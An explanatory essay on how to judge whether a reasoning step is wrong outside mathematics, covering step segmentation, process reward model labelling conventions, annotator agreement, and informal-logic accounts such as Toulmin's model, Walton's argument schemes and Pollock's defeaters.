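# What counts as a wrong reasoning step outside mathematics

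## Reasoning steps and how mathematics labels them

A reasoning trace is the written sequence of steps by which a person or an AI model moves from a question to an answer. Examples include a pupil's algebra, a judge's opinion, a doctor's note that works from symptoms to a diagnosis, and the text that a language model writes before it commits to an answer. A step label marks one step of the trace as, for example, correct, incorrect or neutral. In mathematics, labelling a step mostly means applying rules that everyone accepts. In law, medicine, strategy and ethics, equally qualified people may disagree about whether a step was a mistake, and a mistaken step may still lead to a good answer or be one that the writer takes back a few lines later. The best-known labelling methods come from work on mathematics problems, and some of their assumptions hold only in mathematics.

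A step label is a judgment of the written argument, not of whether that argument produced the answer. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), a collection of tests in which models infer explanations from evidence, treats reasoning traces as outputs that an observer can study, without assuming that they record the computation inside the model. Similarly, people often write down their reasons after making up their minds.

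Teachers label steps to find out where a student went wrong. In *MathEDU* (2025), for instance, a tutoring model has to judge the student's answer, identify the incorrect equations in the working and write feedback. People who must rely on a decision, or audit it, also need more than the result. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) gives the example of question answering, where a user can hardly trust even a correct answer without seeing its sources. Developers of AI models want to know why a model fails. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) that final-answer accuracy helps little with this, since a model can also get answers right by recalling them or by loose association.

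Developers also train models on step labels, usually through a reward model, which scores another model's output. An outcome reward model learns only from labels of final answers and gives one score to a whole trace, while a process reward model scores each step. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several traces for the same question, or as the reward in further training. Outcome labels are easy to produce in mathematics because a program can compare the final answer with an answer key. A process reward model needs labels that show which steps are wrong. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They saw no simple way to automate step labelling, so they hired people to do it.

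### Where one step ends

Labeling steps requires first deciding where each one begins and ends. *TRACES* (2026), a study that sorts steps by type, found no agreed definition of a step in the literature. The most common rule puts a boundary at every blank line, because language models tend to leave one between thoughts. This rule is easy to apply, but *Reasoning Jury* (2026) points out that it can split a piece of code, a multi-line derivation, or a list of cases. Some developers tell the model to number its own steps. Others have a model divide the text by purpose, as in *StepWiser* (2025), where a new chunk starts whenever the aim of the reasoning changes. The instructions in *AutoData* (2026) define a step as one move from premises to a conclusion and don't count a plain statement of fact as a step.

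A short trace shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose someone has to decide whether a tenant gave notice in time, and writes:

> The lease requires notice sixty days before it ends. It ends on 30 June, so the tenant had until 15 May. The tenant wrote on 28 April, so the notice was in time.

Sixty days before 30 June is 1 May. The deadline in the second sentence is therefore wrong, although the answer is right.

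| Cut | Number of steps | What an annotator can mark wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | 1 | The whole trace, with its correct conclusion |
| Sentences | 3 | The second sentence, and perhaps the third, which relies on it |
| Single claims | 5 | The claim that the tenant had until 15 May |
| Inferences only | 2 | The move from the rule and the end date to the deadline |

Suppose the lease actually requires ninety days' notice. Notice was then due by 1 April, so the tenant was late, and the mistake in the first sentence makes the answer wrong. An annotator who counts only inferences cannot label that mistake, because the first sentence states a rule and infers nothing.

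Longer steps are also more likely to count as wrong. In *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026), a step is a factual error if any claim in it is incorrect or lacks support in medical knowledge, so a correct step joined to an incorrect one becomes part of an error. Step length also affects the score of a whole solution when it is calculated as Lightman and colleagues do, by multiplying the scores of the individual steps. If a reward model gives every step 0.95, a solution scores 0.77 when divided into five steps and 0.36 when divided into twenty.

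The same splitting rule also affects models differently. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) split the traces of four models at blank lines, with a cap of eight units, and reports exclusion rates between 0 and 14 per cent. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had the same problem in *ProcessBench*, a benchmark for finding errors in mathematical solutions. Some solutions were split into fragments that made no complete point, while others packed several points into a paragraph. The researchers removed every line break and had a language model insert new ones before any annotator saw the text.

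### Three conventions from mathematics

PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues released in 2023, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 problems. Under the labelling instructions, a step was neutral if it was appropriate in context, reasonable, correct and easy to verify. It was positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and everything else was negative. One problem asks for the numerator x of a fraction that equals 2/5 and has the denominator 3x − 7. Under these instructions, the line 5x = 2(3x − 7) would be positive, a reminder that x is the number to find would be neutral, and 5x = 6x − 7 would be negative. Even a correct computation would be negative if the labeller could not easily check it.

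The paper's main text explains the neutral label differently, as a mark of ambiguity for steps that are subtly misleading or for poor suggestions that are technically valid. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because a subtly misleading step is hardly appropriate and reasonable. Lightman and colleagues used the label for ambiguous steps so that they could decide later whether to count them as positive or negative. *VersaPRM* (2025) extends a similar scheme beyond mathematics to many subjects, with the labels GOOD, OK and BAD. It keeps the rule that a step is bad if checking it takes extensive effort, so a lawyer's accurate citation of an obscure case could be labelled BAD for that reason alone.

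Lightman and colleagues also stopped labelling at the first incorrect step, partly to keep the comparison with outcome labels simple and partly to save labour. In ProcessBench, by Zheng and colleagues, a model only has to identify the earliest wrong step or conclude that there is none. An error may be a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept or a missing condition that the solution needs. Zheng and colleagues ignore the steps after the first error because they are hard to judge. If one step calculates x = 2 when x is 3, the next steps may follow the rules of algebra but use the wrong value.

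The convention was still current in 2026. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, write the probability that the first error falls on step j as

P(first error at j) = c₁ × c₂ × … × cⱼ₋₁ × (1 − cⱼ),

where each c is the reward model's probability that the step in question is correct. Steps after j do not occur in the formula. When developers train a model on it, those steps make no difference to what the model learns about that trace, whether they compound the mistake or repair it.

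Because human labels are expensive, *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps automatically. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate this, it has a model write several completions, called rollouts, continuing from the end of that step (eight in the paper's experiments), and compares each final answer with the answer key. The soft label is the share of rollouts that end in the correct answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one rollout does and 0 if none does. With three successes in eight, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

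The hard label can easily mark a false step as correct. If the completing model recovers from a false step one time in five, the chance that at least one of eight independent rollouts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, about 83 per cent, so the step will usually be labelled correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) still lists these two formulas as the common ones.

### True, or likely to succeed

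A "correct" step can mean one that is true and follows from the evidence and earlier steps, or one that will probably lead to the right answer. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey, distinguishes validity, the absence of errors in a step, from utility, the step's contribution to reaching the right answer. A false step can have high utility if the model tends to correct the mistake later or guesses the answer anyway, and a true step can have low utility because it opens a dead end or because the model that writes the rollouts is weak. Rollouts from a stronger model could then give the same step a better label, even though the step is no more true than before. PRM800K's positive label combines validity and utility, since it requires a step to be right and to make progress.

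Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that training on rollout labels makes a reward model work partly like a value model, which predicts future success. They trained reward models on different kinds of labels and tested them on ProcessBench, with a score that combines accuracy on faulty and on faultless solutions. A model trained on 860,000 samples with rollout labels scored 40.1, one trained on the same solutions with each step labelled by a language model scored 46.5, and one trained on only 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K scored 56.5. The human data covered different solutions, so the comparison between the first two models better isolates the effect of the labelling method.

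When the reward models had to pick the best of eight solutions, and only the final answer counted, the order narrowly reversed, with 65.9 per cent for rollout labels and 64.9 per cent for human labels. Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions in which the rollouts and the judging model agreed on where the error was, which removed about 60 per cent of the data. Some of this disagreement is surely noise in both sets of labels, but they are unlikely to have measured the same thing.

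The term "process reward model" is still used with both meanings, so readers have to check which one applies to a given model. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats the quality of a step as the probability that the final answer will be correct, while *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) labels a step by whether it is valid given the steps before it.

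### What the conventions take for granted

All of this assumes that annotators share one standard for a valid step, and that each problem has one right answer, which developers need to check rollouts and assign outcome labels. It also assumes that a valid inference stays valid, as in a proof, where no later discovery can undo a step as long as the premises stand. Steps after the first error are treated as void, or at least as too ambiguous to label.

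Mathematics meets the first condition only roughly. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level expertise, gave them reference solutions, and collected opinions on each solution until three agreed, up to a maximum of five. They still had to discard about 30 per cent of the solutions, nearly all because the annotators did not agree.

Outside mathematics the trouble goes deeper:

- In law, judges on the same court can read the same statute and the same facts and reach opposite results with respectable reasons, and a ruling may rest on two independent grounds, so that an error in one leaves the other standing.
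- In medicine much inference is defeasible, meaning that it is reasonable on present information but open to withdrawal when more is known: a doctor may be right to suspect one disease in the morning and right to drop it when the test comes back.
- In strategy a decision plays out once, against opponents who react, so nobody has eight rollouts to count and the one result may owe more to luck than to the step.
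- In ethics, careful people start from different principles, and a step that seems plainly sound to someone who weighs total welfare may seem plainly unsound to someone who thinks a promise binds.

Some researchers have already dropped the rule about later steps. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), for example, labels each later step by whether it relies on the earlier mistake or corrects it.

### Measuring agreement

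If no key settles what is right, the usual check on step labels is whether independent annotators give the same ones. The plain percentage of matching labels flatters them, because two people who mark nearly everything correct will agree most of the time without looking. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two annotators, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

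Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance, and negative for agreement below that level. Suppose two annotators label 100 steps, and each marks 90 correct and 10 incorrect. They agree on 86 steps, only three of which both marked incorrect. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.04 / 0.18, or 0.22.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of annotators, even if some of them didn't label every step. It can also weight disagreements by size, so that positive against negative counts more than positive against neutral, whereas Cohen's kappa in its basic form weights all disagreements equally.

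Agreement depends heavily on what annotators have to judge. *PRO-Step* (2026), which studies models that search for documents before they answer, reports an audit of machine-made step labels. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for steps that ran a search, and 0.12 for the reasoning steps in between, which made up about a tenth of the audit. The paper attributes the low figure to the question annotators had to answer about those reasoning steps, which was whether the step added useful new information.

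## What informal logic says can be wrong with a step

In the *PRO-Step* audit, annotators agreed least when the question they had to answer was the most loosely defined. Most questions about a step outside mathematics are also loosely defined, so annotators need an account of what would make the step wrong. Philosophers have worked on such accounts since the 1970s in informal logic, the study of arguments in ordinary language, such as those made in courtrooms, clinics and newspapers. Many of them had tried to teach students to judge everyday arguments with formal logic and found that it did not fit those arguments.

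### Why deductive validity is the wrong test

An argument is deductively valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. Every step of a proof must meet this condition, but most good steps outside mathematics do not. The philosopher John Pollock gives everyday examples in *Defeasible Reasoning*. Someone concludes that a wall is grey because it looks grey, but it may be a white wall in dim light. Someone drops a bunch of keys and expects them to fall, but a tornado could carry them off. Someone reads 2:45 on one clock tower, turns round, reads 2:45 on another and concludes that the clocks agree, which assumes that the first clock did not jump in the meantime. These steps are invalid, but people would not normally call them mistakes. A diagnosis from symptoms is invalid in the same way, so an annotator who marked every invalid step as wrong would mark most of a medical note.

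Adding the premise "if P, then C" makes any of these steps from reasons P to a conclusion C valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* gives the example of an argument that a diet pill must work miracles because the television doctor Dr. Oz says it does. The premise "if Dr. Oz says this, it must be true" makes the argument valid but no better. Some philosophers recommend rebuilding all arguments this way because it exposes hidden assumptions, while others find the result artificial. The dispute matters little for labelling, because almost every step is invalid without the extra premise, and the annotator still has to decide whether to believe that premise once it is added.

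A valid step can also be a bad one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* discusses this argument: all members of the committee are old Etonians, Fortesque is a member, so Fortesque is an old Etonian. If we can know the first premise only by checking every member, including Fortesque, the argument begs the question, because we must already know the conclusion to know the premise. If we know the premise from a bylaw that admits only old Etonians, the same argument is a good one.

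### Where a mistake can sit: Toulmin's model

The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin wrote *The Uses of Argument* (1958) to oppose the idea that any serious argument can take the form of a geometry proof. The book is best known for its layout of arguments with six elements, which Verheij explains in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (2009) using Toulmin's own example.

A speaker claims that Harry is a British subject. If asked for evidence, the speaker gives a datum, that Harry was born in Bermuda. If asked why that supports the claim, the speaker gives a warrant, the rule that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. Because the rule holds only generally, the claim needs the qualifier "presumably". If someone questions the rule itself, the speaker cites its backing, here the statutes on nationality. The rule does not apply under certain conditions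 of rebuttal, for instance if both of Harry's parents were aliens or if he has become an American citizen.

A mistake can sit at any of these parts, and the correction differs each time:

| Part | A mistake about Harry |
|---|---|
| Datum | Harry was born in Barbados |
| Warrant | The writer reasons from the rule that anyone who has lived in Bermuda is British |
| Backing | The statute behind the rule was no longer in force |
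| Qualifier | The writer concludes that Harry is *certainly* British |
| Rebuttal | The file shows that both parents were aliens, and the writer ignores it |
| Claim | The question was whether Harry may vote, and his nationality does not settle it |

An annotator with only the labels "correct" and "incorrect" would give all six the same label. The mistake in the qualifier is unusual because changing one word fixes it. Model-written traces probably contain many mistakes of this kind, using "therefore" where the evidence supports only "likely".

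Toulmin also distinguishes a datum, which supports a claim, from the absence of a rebuttal, which only rules out an exception. Harry's birth in Bermuda creates a presumption that he is British, while the fact that his parents were not aliens only removes one way it could fail. A trace that concludes Harry is British without mentioning his birthplace has no argument, but leaving out his parents may be fine if nothing in the file raises a doubt about them.

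Fields differ most in what backs their warrants. Toulmin compares three warrants of the same form, which let a reasoner presume that a whale is a mammal, a Bermudan is British and a Saudi is Muslim. A zoological classification backs the first, a statute the second and population statistics the third. Counting passports would be the wrong kind of evidence for the warrant about Bermudans, even if the count agreed with it. To check a warrant, an annotator therefore has to know what counts as backing in the field, which they can't learn by reading the trace closely.

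### Acceptable, relevant and sufficient

In the textbook *Logical Self-Defense* (1977), Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair call an argument good if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient for it. This standard replaces the logician's ideal, which is a valid argument whose premises are true. Failures to meet the three criteria fall into three broad classes of error, respectively the problematic premise, the irrelevant reason and the hasty conclusion.

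A premise can be acceptable even if nobody can yet call it true, such as a planner's reasonable estimate. A true premise can also be unacceptable, as when a lawyer's argument fails because it relies on a fact that the rules of procedure exclude from the hearing. Johnson and Blair define acceptability relative to an audience, which makes labelling difficult because a bad premise would count as acceptable if the audience were credulous. In practice, a labelling guide has to name the audience, such as a competent doctor in the relevant specialty.

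Testing relevance and sufficiency separately helps annotators more than a single test of validity could. It lets them distinguish a reason that gives no support from one that gives too little, which more evidence of the same kind could fix. A relevant reason can also be outweighed by others. Annotators should test sufficiency at the step that draws the conclusion. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a murder case, a witness says the accused pulled the trigger, the bullet came from a gun he owned, and he had written an email promising to "get" the victim. None of this evidence proves guilt on its own, so an annotator who tested each step for sufficiency would find three errors in a strong case.

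Johnson and Blair don't define relevance or sufficiency in the book. They explain them by examples and leave the rest to intuition, so two annotators who apply the criteria faithfully can still disagree about how much support is enough. In *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, written after thirty years of criticism, Blair keeps the three criteria but greatly changes their roles.

### Schemes and critical questions: the argument from expert opinion

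The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton tried to specify what counts as "enough support" for each pattern of reasoning. An argument scheme is one such pattern with a list of critical questions, each pointing to a way an argument of that pattern can fail. According to Godden and Walton (2007), using a scheme successfully creates a presumption in favour of the conclusion and shifts the burden of proof to whoever objects.

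The scheme that Walton worked out most fully is the argument from expert opinion, which turns up constantly in law and medicine. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, gives it in this form: source E is an expert in a subject domain that contains proposition A; E asserts that A is true; therefore A is true. There are six basic critical questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on informal logic tests a similar scheme on a student essay which argues that nobody should stockpile nuclear weapons, because Einstein said it would lead to even more terrible destruction. Walton's questions apply to it as follows:

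- **Expertise: how credible is E as an expert source?** Einstein was a renowned physicist, so the essay starts well.
- **Field: is E an expert in the field that A belongs to?** This is the essay's main weakness. Whether states should stockpile weapons is a political and social question, and a physicist has no special standing on it.
- **Opinion: what did E assert that implies A?** Einstein made a prediction about destruction. It implies that nobody should stockpile only if the risk outweighs whatever the weapons might prevent, which the essay takes for granted.
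- **Trustworthiness: is E personally reliable as a source?** The essay gives no reason for doubt.
- **Consistency: does A agree with what other experts assert?** Other experts on military matters disagree with Einstein.
- **Backup evidence: does E have evidence for A?** The essay mentions none.

A list like this could go on for ever, since each question has sub-questions (is the expert biased, honest, conscientious?), and no trace contains answers to all of them. Walton noticed that some questions defeat an argument as soon as someone asks them, while others do so only if the questioner brings evidence. The Carneades Argumentation System, a computer model of argument that Walton helped to develop, includes this distinction. If someone asks what evidence the expert has, the person who cited the expert must produce some, or the argument fails. If someone asks whether the expert is a liar, "of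 course not" is enough until the questioner can point to a lie. Someone who objects that other experts disagree must likewise show that they do.

A written trace usually has no opponent, so the annotator takes the questioner's part. The division of labour between arguer and questioner carries over fairly well. A trace has a gap that counts against it if it relies on a specialist's opinion with no hint of the basis for that opinion, but it does not have to establish the specialist's honesty unless something in the file casts doubt on it.

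Moti Mizrahi, a philosopher whom Walton answers in the same article, thinks arguments from expert opinion don't deserve this defense. Mizrahi cites studies in which experts did only slightly better than chance, and concludes that "an expert says so" is weak support for a claim even when the expert did say so. Walton replies that Mizrahi tested the scheme without its questions, which are meant to catch the mistake of accepting a claim merely because an expert made it. The reply is fair. But Walton's examples cannot settle whether experts who pass all six questions are right much more often than those who do not, because that is an empirical question.

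### Defeaters

Critical questions matter because, outside a proof, new information can undo a good inference. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed this out for the law in 1949. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* recounts his point that a claim can meet the standard definition of a contract and still fail because of exceptional circumstances, and that a judge has to rule on the incomplete facts the two parties present. Information that undoes a defeasible inference is called a defeater.

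Pollock distinguishes two ways of undoing an inference. Suppose all the swans anyone has observed are white, and someone concludes that all swans are white. Then Herbert, an ornithologist, tells them that some swans are not white. His report is a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think the conclusion false. Simon, who is very reliable, then says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is an undercutting defeater, because it gives a reason to doubt that Herbert's report indicates the truth about swans. It gives no reason to think that all swans are white, since even an incompetent ornithologist may be right by accident.

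Undercutting is easy to overlook in a trace because nothing in the text contradicts the conclusion. Suppose a doctor infers an infection from a positive blood culture. If a second culture is negative, the two results conflict. If the laboratory instead reports that the sample was contaminated, the doctor loses the reason for inferring an infection, but the patient may still be infected. A later step that treats the patient as healthy because of the report would be wrong.

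A defeating reason can itself be defeated. Simon's remark defeats Herbert's report, so the original conclusion about swans is reasonable again, though the facts about swans never changed. Sometimes two reasons cancel each other. Pollock imagines people in a windowless room who hear from one reliable person that it is raining and from another that it is not. With no other evidence, they should withhold judgment, and someone who concludes that it is raining has made a mistake even if it is raining.

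### A definition that annotators can use

Together, these accounts give a working definition. A step is wrong if the reasons for it, given the information available at the time, fall short of the standard of proof that applies. Only gaps that the reasoner had the burden of filling count against the step. The available information has to include what a competent person in that position would have looked up, or reasoners could excuse a bad step by not checking.

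Carneades gives a fairly exact idea of what a standard of proof is. It assigns weights to the arguments for and against a conclusion and offers four standards, which Walton lists from the weakest to the strictest:

| Standard | What the conclusion needs |
|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | At least one applicable argument |
| Preponderance of evidence | The strongest argument for it outweighs the strongest against it |
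| Clear and convincing evidence | In addition, the strongest argument for it exceeds a threshold α, and its lead exceeds a threshold β |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | In addition, the strongest argument against it stays below a threshold γ |

Suppose the strongest argument for a conclusion weighs 0.7, the strongest against it weighs 0.4, and users have set the thresholds α at 0.6, β at 0.2 and γ at 0.3. The conclusion meets the first three standards but fails the last, because the opposing argument's weight of 0.4 is above γ. Drawing the conclusion is therefore a correct step in most civil cases but a wrong one in a criminal case. The model is crude. It uses only the strongest argument on each side, so a second independent witness adds nothing, and Walton concedes that the system has no solution yet for evidence that accumulates. It also gives no guidance on where to set the thresholds.

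Walton's main example, which tests all three parts of the definition, is a real dispute over whether a statue was forged. In 1985 the J. Paul Getty Museum in California paid seven million dollars for a kouros, a Greek statue of a standing youth. The geologist Norman Herz estimated a 90 per cent probability that the marble came from the island of Thasos. Another geologist, Stanley Margolis, found that magnesium had leached out of the stone's surface. He concluded that this could only have happened over many centuries, so no forger could have made the statue. But a letter about the statue's earlier ownership, dated 1952, carried a postcode that did not exist until 1972. In the 1990s Miriam Kastner, a marine chemist, produced the same kind of surface change in a laboratory.

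Kastner's result undercuts Margolis's inference from the statue's surface to its age, but does not show that the statue is a forgery. The inference was reasonable given what was known in the 1980s, but repeating it without comment after Kastner's experiment would be a mistake. Whether a step is wrong also depends on the standard of proof. Walton thinks that the case for the statue could win on a preponderance of evidence, but that experts rightly ask for more because the trade is full of clever forgers. On that view, "so it is genuine" is a wrong step, though "so it is more likely genuine than not" might be a correct one. The burden of proof is on a museum that wants to call a statue ancient. It has to show where the statue has been, and a sceptic does not have to find the forger. The museum's label for this statue reads "Greek, about 530 BC, or modern forgery".

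The definition also separates "wrong" from "false", since a correct step can lead to a false conclusion and a wrong one to a true conclusion. A label that follows the definition therefore means little unless the labelling guide specifies the information, the standard and the burden beforehand. The guides for mathematics could leave them out because proof sets all three.

### How much an annotator may fill in

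Nobody writes down every premise, so an annotator usually has to supply one before judging a step. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a Humane Society coordinator supported a prison sentence for an organiser of dog fights, arguing that the usual minor penalties were not a sufficient deterrent. The argument needs two more premises, that penalties should deter and that prison would deter better, and both are open to question. Someone who thinks punishment should serve restitution will reject the first, and the step then fails even if everything the coordinator said is true.

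Since there are always several ways to fill a gap, most informal logicians follow the principle of charity, which is to choose the reading that makes the argument as credible as possible. Often this means adding the weakest premise that still connects the reasons to the conclusion. In the trace about the lease, for example, the tenant had to give sixty days' notice before 30 June. The missing premise in "The tenant wrote on 28 April, so the notice was in time" might be that a notice counts from the day the tenant writes it, which is a sweeping claim about leases and quite possibly false. It might instead be only that this letter reached the landlord by the deadline. A charitable reader would choose the second premise because it is narrower.

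The annotator then has to judge that assumption, and the judgment depends on which deadline they use. The trace gave the deadline as 15 May, which left the letter seventeen days to arrive, but the true deadline was 1 May, which left three. With so little time, the assumption is a real weakness, although hardly anyone would have questioned it under the writer's mistaken date.

Charity needs a limit, because the weakest premise that completes any argument is "if these reasons are true, so is the conclusion", and an annotator who supplied and accepted it would never find an error. A workable rule is that annotators may supply a premise the writer was evidently relying on, but not new evidence or a better argument, and must assess that premise as if the writer had stated it. The writer could fairly leave the point unstated if the file contains the landlord's receipt, dated 29 April. But if the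 annotator knows only from elsewhere that the letter arrived, the step is still unsupported, even though the conclusion is true.

Some labelling schemes from mathematics are uncharitable by this measure. *VersaPRM*'s rule against steps that are hard to check makes the writer responsible for all the explanation, which is reasonable for a proof. But specialists writing for other specialists leave out what they all know, and an annotator from outside the specialty will mark gaps where its members would see none.

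### Why the name of a fallacy is not a verdict

An annotator could check each step against a list of fallacies, such as the ad hominem attack, the slippery slope and the appeal to authority, and mark the step wrong if it commits one. Charles Hamblin criticized the textbook version of this approach in *Fallacies* (1970), calling the usual chapter on the subject "as debased, worn-out and dogmatic a treatment as could be imagined". One problem was the definition he found there, of a fallacy as an argument that seems valid but is not. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on fallacies explains, this definition excludes begging the question, which is deductively valid, and includes every good argument from experience that seems valid, because no argument from experience is deductively valid.

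An argument is valid if it has a valid form, but the philosopher Gerald Massey pointed out that a valid argument can have an invalid form as well. "If it is raining, it is raining; it is raining; so it is raining" has the form of affirming the consequent (if P then Q; Q; so P), a standard formal fallacy, but it is valid because its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true. An annotator who spots this form in a step has therefore not shown that the step is invalid. According to *Notes to Fallacies* (Hansen 2024), Trudy Govier and Johnson doubted that this matters much for informal logic, and it does matter less when the test is sufficiency rather than validity.

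Walton answered Hamblin by treating most of the traditional fallacies as schemes that people use fairly in some settings and unfairly in others. In a Danish television debate about separating church and state, a speaker told viewers not to listen to an opponent who, the speaker said, wanted the separation for personal reasons. This is a textbook ad hominem, an attack on the person instead of the argument, but it also alleges a conflict of interest, which viewers had some reason to care about if it was true. Churchill argued that the Munich Agreement would embolden Nazi Germany and eventually endanger Britain. This was a slippery slope argument, and many people think it was sound. Whether such arguments are fair depends on the answers to the critical questions, in these cases whether the opponent really stands to gain and how likely each link of the chain is.

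Whether a step is wrong can depend on the setting, even when the words stay the same. "Join our demonstration or we will evict you" is nasty but gives its hearer a reason to act, and threats of a strike are a normal part of wage bargaining. But a threat gives no reason to believe anything, as in "Believe that our candidate is the best or we will evict you". Walton once explained fallacies in general as illicit shifts of this sort, from one kind of dialogue to another, but later turned to other explanations. His 1995 definition still requires that a fallacy fall short of some standard of correctness and hinder the goal of the dialogue, and both conditions vary with the setting.

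Some traditional fallacy names imply an error. "Hasty generalisation" means that the sample was too small, and "equivocation" means that a word changed its meaning in a way that broke the argument. An annotator who uses either name is claiming that the step is wrong, and should give a reason. "Ad hominem" and "appeal to authority" only describe a pattern of argument. If an annotation form lists both kinds of name together, its labels will mix verdicts with descriptions, and anyone who trains a model on those labels won't be able to tell which are which.

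### Does "relative to a standard" make "wrong" empty?

If a step is wrong only relative to a standard, a writer seems able to escape any criticism by choosing a lower standard. The worry is worse for whole fields, because Toulmin held that fields have their own standards, and astrologers have standards too. Andrew Pineau, in a master's thesis at McMaster University, argues that field-dependent standards do lead to an unacceptably strong relativism. Bermejo-Luque, in *Toulmin's Model of Argument and the Question of Relativism*, argues that the model does not necessarily lead to relativism.

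A step can still be plainly wrong where the standard is lower, because the court, the clinic or the labelling guide sets that standard before anyone writes the trace. Some steps fail under every standard. Even the "scintilla of evidence" standard requires one applicable argument, so a reason with no bearing on the conclusion is wrong in a chat between friends as well as in a murder trial.

Astrology is a harder case. Toulmin treated a field's ways of arguing as historical facts that better ones can replace, but only through a revolutionary advance in method. That is little help to an annotator who has to judge a step now. His idea of backing is more useful. The astrologer's warrant, that people born under a certain sign will be stubborn, is a claim about births and characters, so statistics can test it just as they test the rule about Saudi Arabians. Some theorists look for rules that hold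 in every field. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst proposed ten for any reasonable discussion, including that nobody may prevent the other side from speaking and that anyone who advances a view must defend it if asked. Rules like these exclude bad conduct in an argument more reliably than bad evidence.

Whether a step is wrong can still depend on what the person judging it believed beforehand. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford measure the strength of an argument by how far it should move a person's degree of belief under Bayes' theorem. Suppose an expert would assert a claim in 80 per cent of the cases where it is true and 20 per cent of those where it is false. For someone who gave the claim a probability of 0.5 beforehand, the expert's word raises it to 0.8. For someone who started at 0.1, it rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. If the standard is "more likely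 than not", the step "the expert says so, so it is true" passes for the first person and fails for the second, although both read the same trace, apply the same standard and have the same opinion of the expert. Instructions can reduce this difference by specifying which background facts annotators should assume, such as how common a disease is among patients of a given age.

That remedy works where such facts exist. In ethics, the backing for a warrant is often another principle, such as that promises are binding, and counting cases can't settle whether to accept it. Two annotators may agree on which unstated premise a step relies on and still label the step differently.

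## Steps that are partly right and steps that are missing

Annotators can also agree on every premise of a step and still label it differently, because the step is right in one respect and wrong in another. Whoever writes the labelling guide has to decide how to combine the two into one label. In other traces, every written step is fine, but the trace leaves out something that the answer needs.

### Four ways to be partly right

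The simplest case is a step with several claims, one of them false. "The lease ends on 30 June and requires thirty days' notice" gives the right end date, but the tenant in the earlier example had to give sixty days' notice. The instructions in *CLATTER* (2025), a method for checking a text against a document, treat a whole claim as unsupported if any component is unsupported. This is reasonable if later steps use the whole claim, but harsh if the false part is an aside.

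A step can also state a true claim too strongly. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found clinical notes that stated a doctor's guess as fact, such as a suspected bruise recorded as a definite diagnosis. Splitting the sentence into smaller claims doesn't help much, because its strength is not a separate claim. A guide could let annotators mark such a step "correct if weakened" and add the missing "probably".

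Some claims are true but irrelevant, such as "the tenant has always paid on time" in a trace about the date of the notice. Labelling guides disagree about how to treat them. *VersaPRM* labels an off-topic step BAD, but under the manual for *MR-GSM8K* (2023), a benchmark of school mathematics, annotators do not mark an unnecessary step as an error unless it causes one. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) labels claims as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual. Only "supported" counts in a claim's favour, but later users can decide otherwise because the labels are separate.

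Finally, a step may give a real reason that other reasons outweigh. This case is the most common outside mathematics and the hardest to label.

### Reasons that are outweighed

The philosopher Carl Wellman described this kind of reasoning in 1971. *Wellman And Govier On Weighing Considerations In Conductive Pro And Contra Arguments* (2010) explains that a conductive argument draws a conclusion about one case from reasons about that same case, and that these reasons support the conclusion without proving it. The argument may give one reason, several reasons for the conclusion, or reasons both for and against it. ICAR's *Conductive Argument* gives Wellman's example of the last type, in which a parent should take their son to the cinema even though the lawn needs mowing, because the film suits children and its run is about to end.

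The state of the lawn is a true and relevant reason, but it is outweighed. An annotator who marks it wrong because the conclusion went the other way has treated an outweighed reason as an irrelevant one. The reasons are also independent of each other. If the film turns out to be running for another month, it is still ideal for children, and the annotator has to judge whether that alone outweighs the state of the lawn. The conclusion of a conductive argument may therefore still hold when one of its reasons is false, whereas a false premise in a proof usually invalidates the steps that depend on it. For this reason, the rule of ignoring everything after the first error suits conductive arguments badly.

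The annotator still has to label the weighing itself. Wellman compared weighing reasons to hefting objects in one's hands, which shows that one is heavier than another without any units. He did not mean weighing them on a balance scale, which would suggest that everyone could read off the same result. Trudy Govier, who developed the idea further, proposed a test. The annotator states the general principle behind a reason, adds "other things being equal", and looks for exceptions. The more exceptions the principle has, the weaker the reason. Govier's example is an argument that voluntary euthanasia should be legalised, partly because this would cut social costs. Closing schools for the blind and ending pensions for everyone over eighty would also cut social costs, but few people would support either, so cutting costs is a weak reason.

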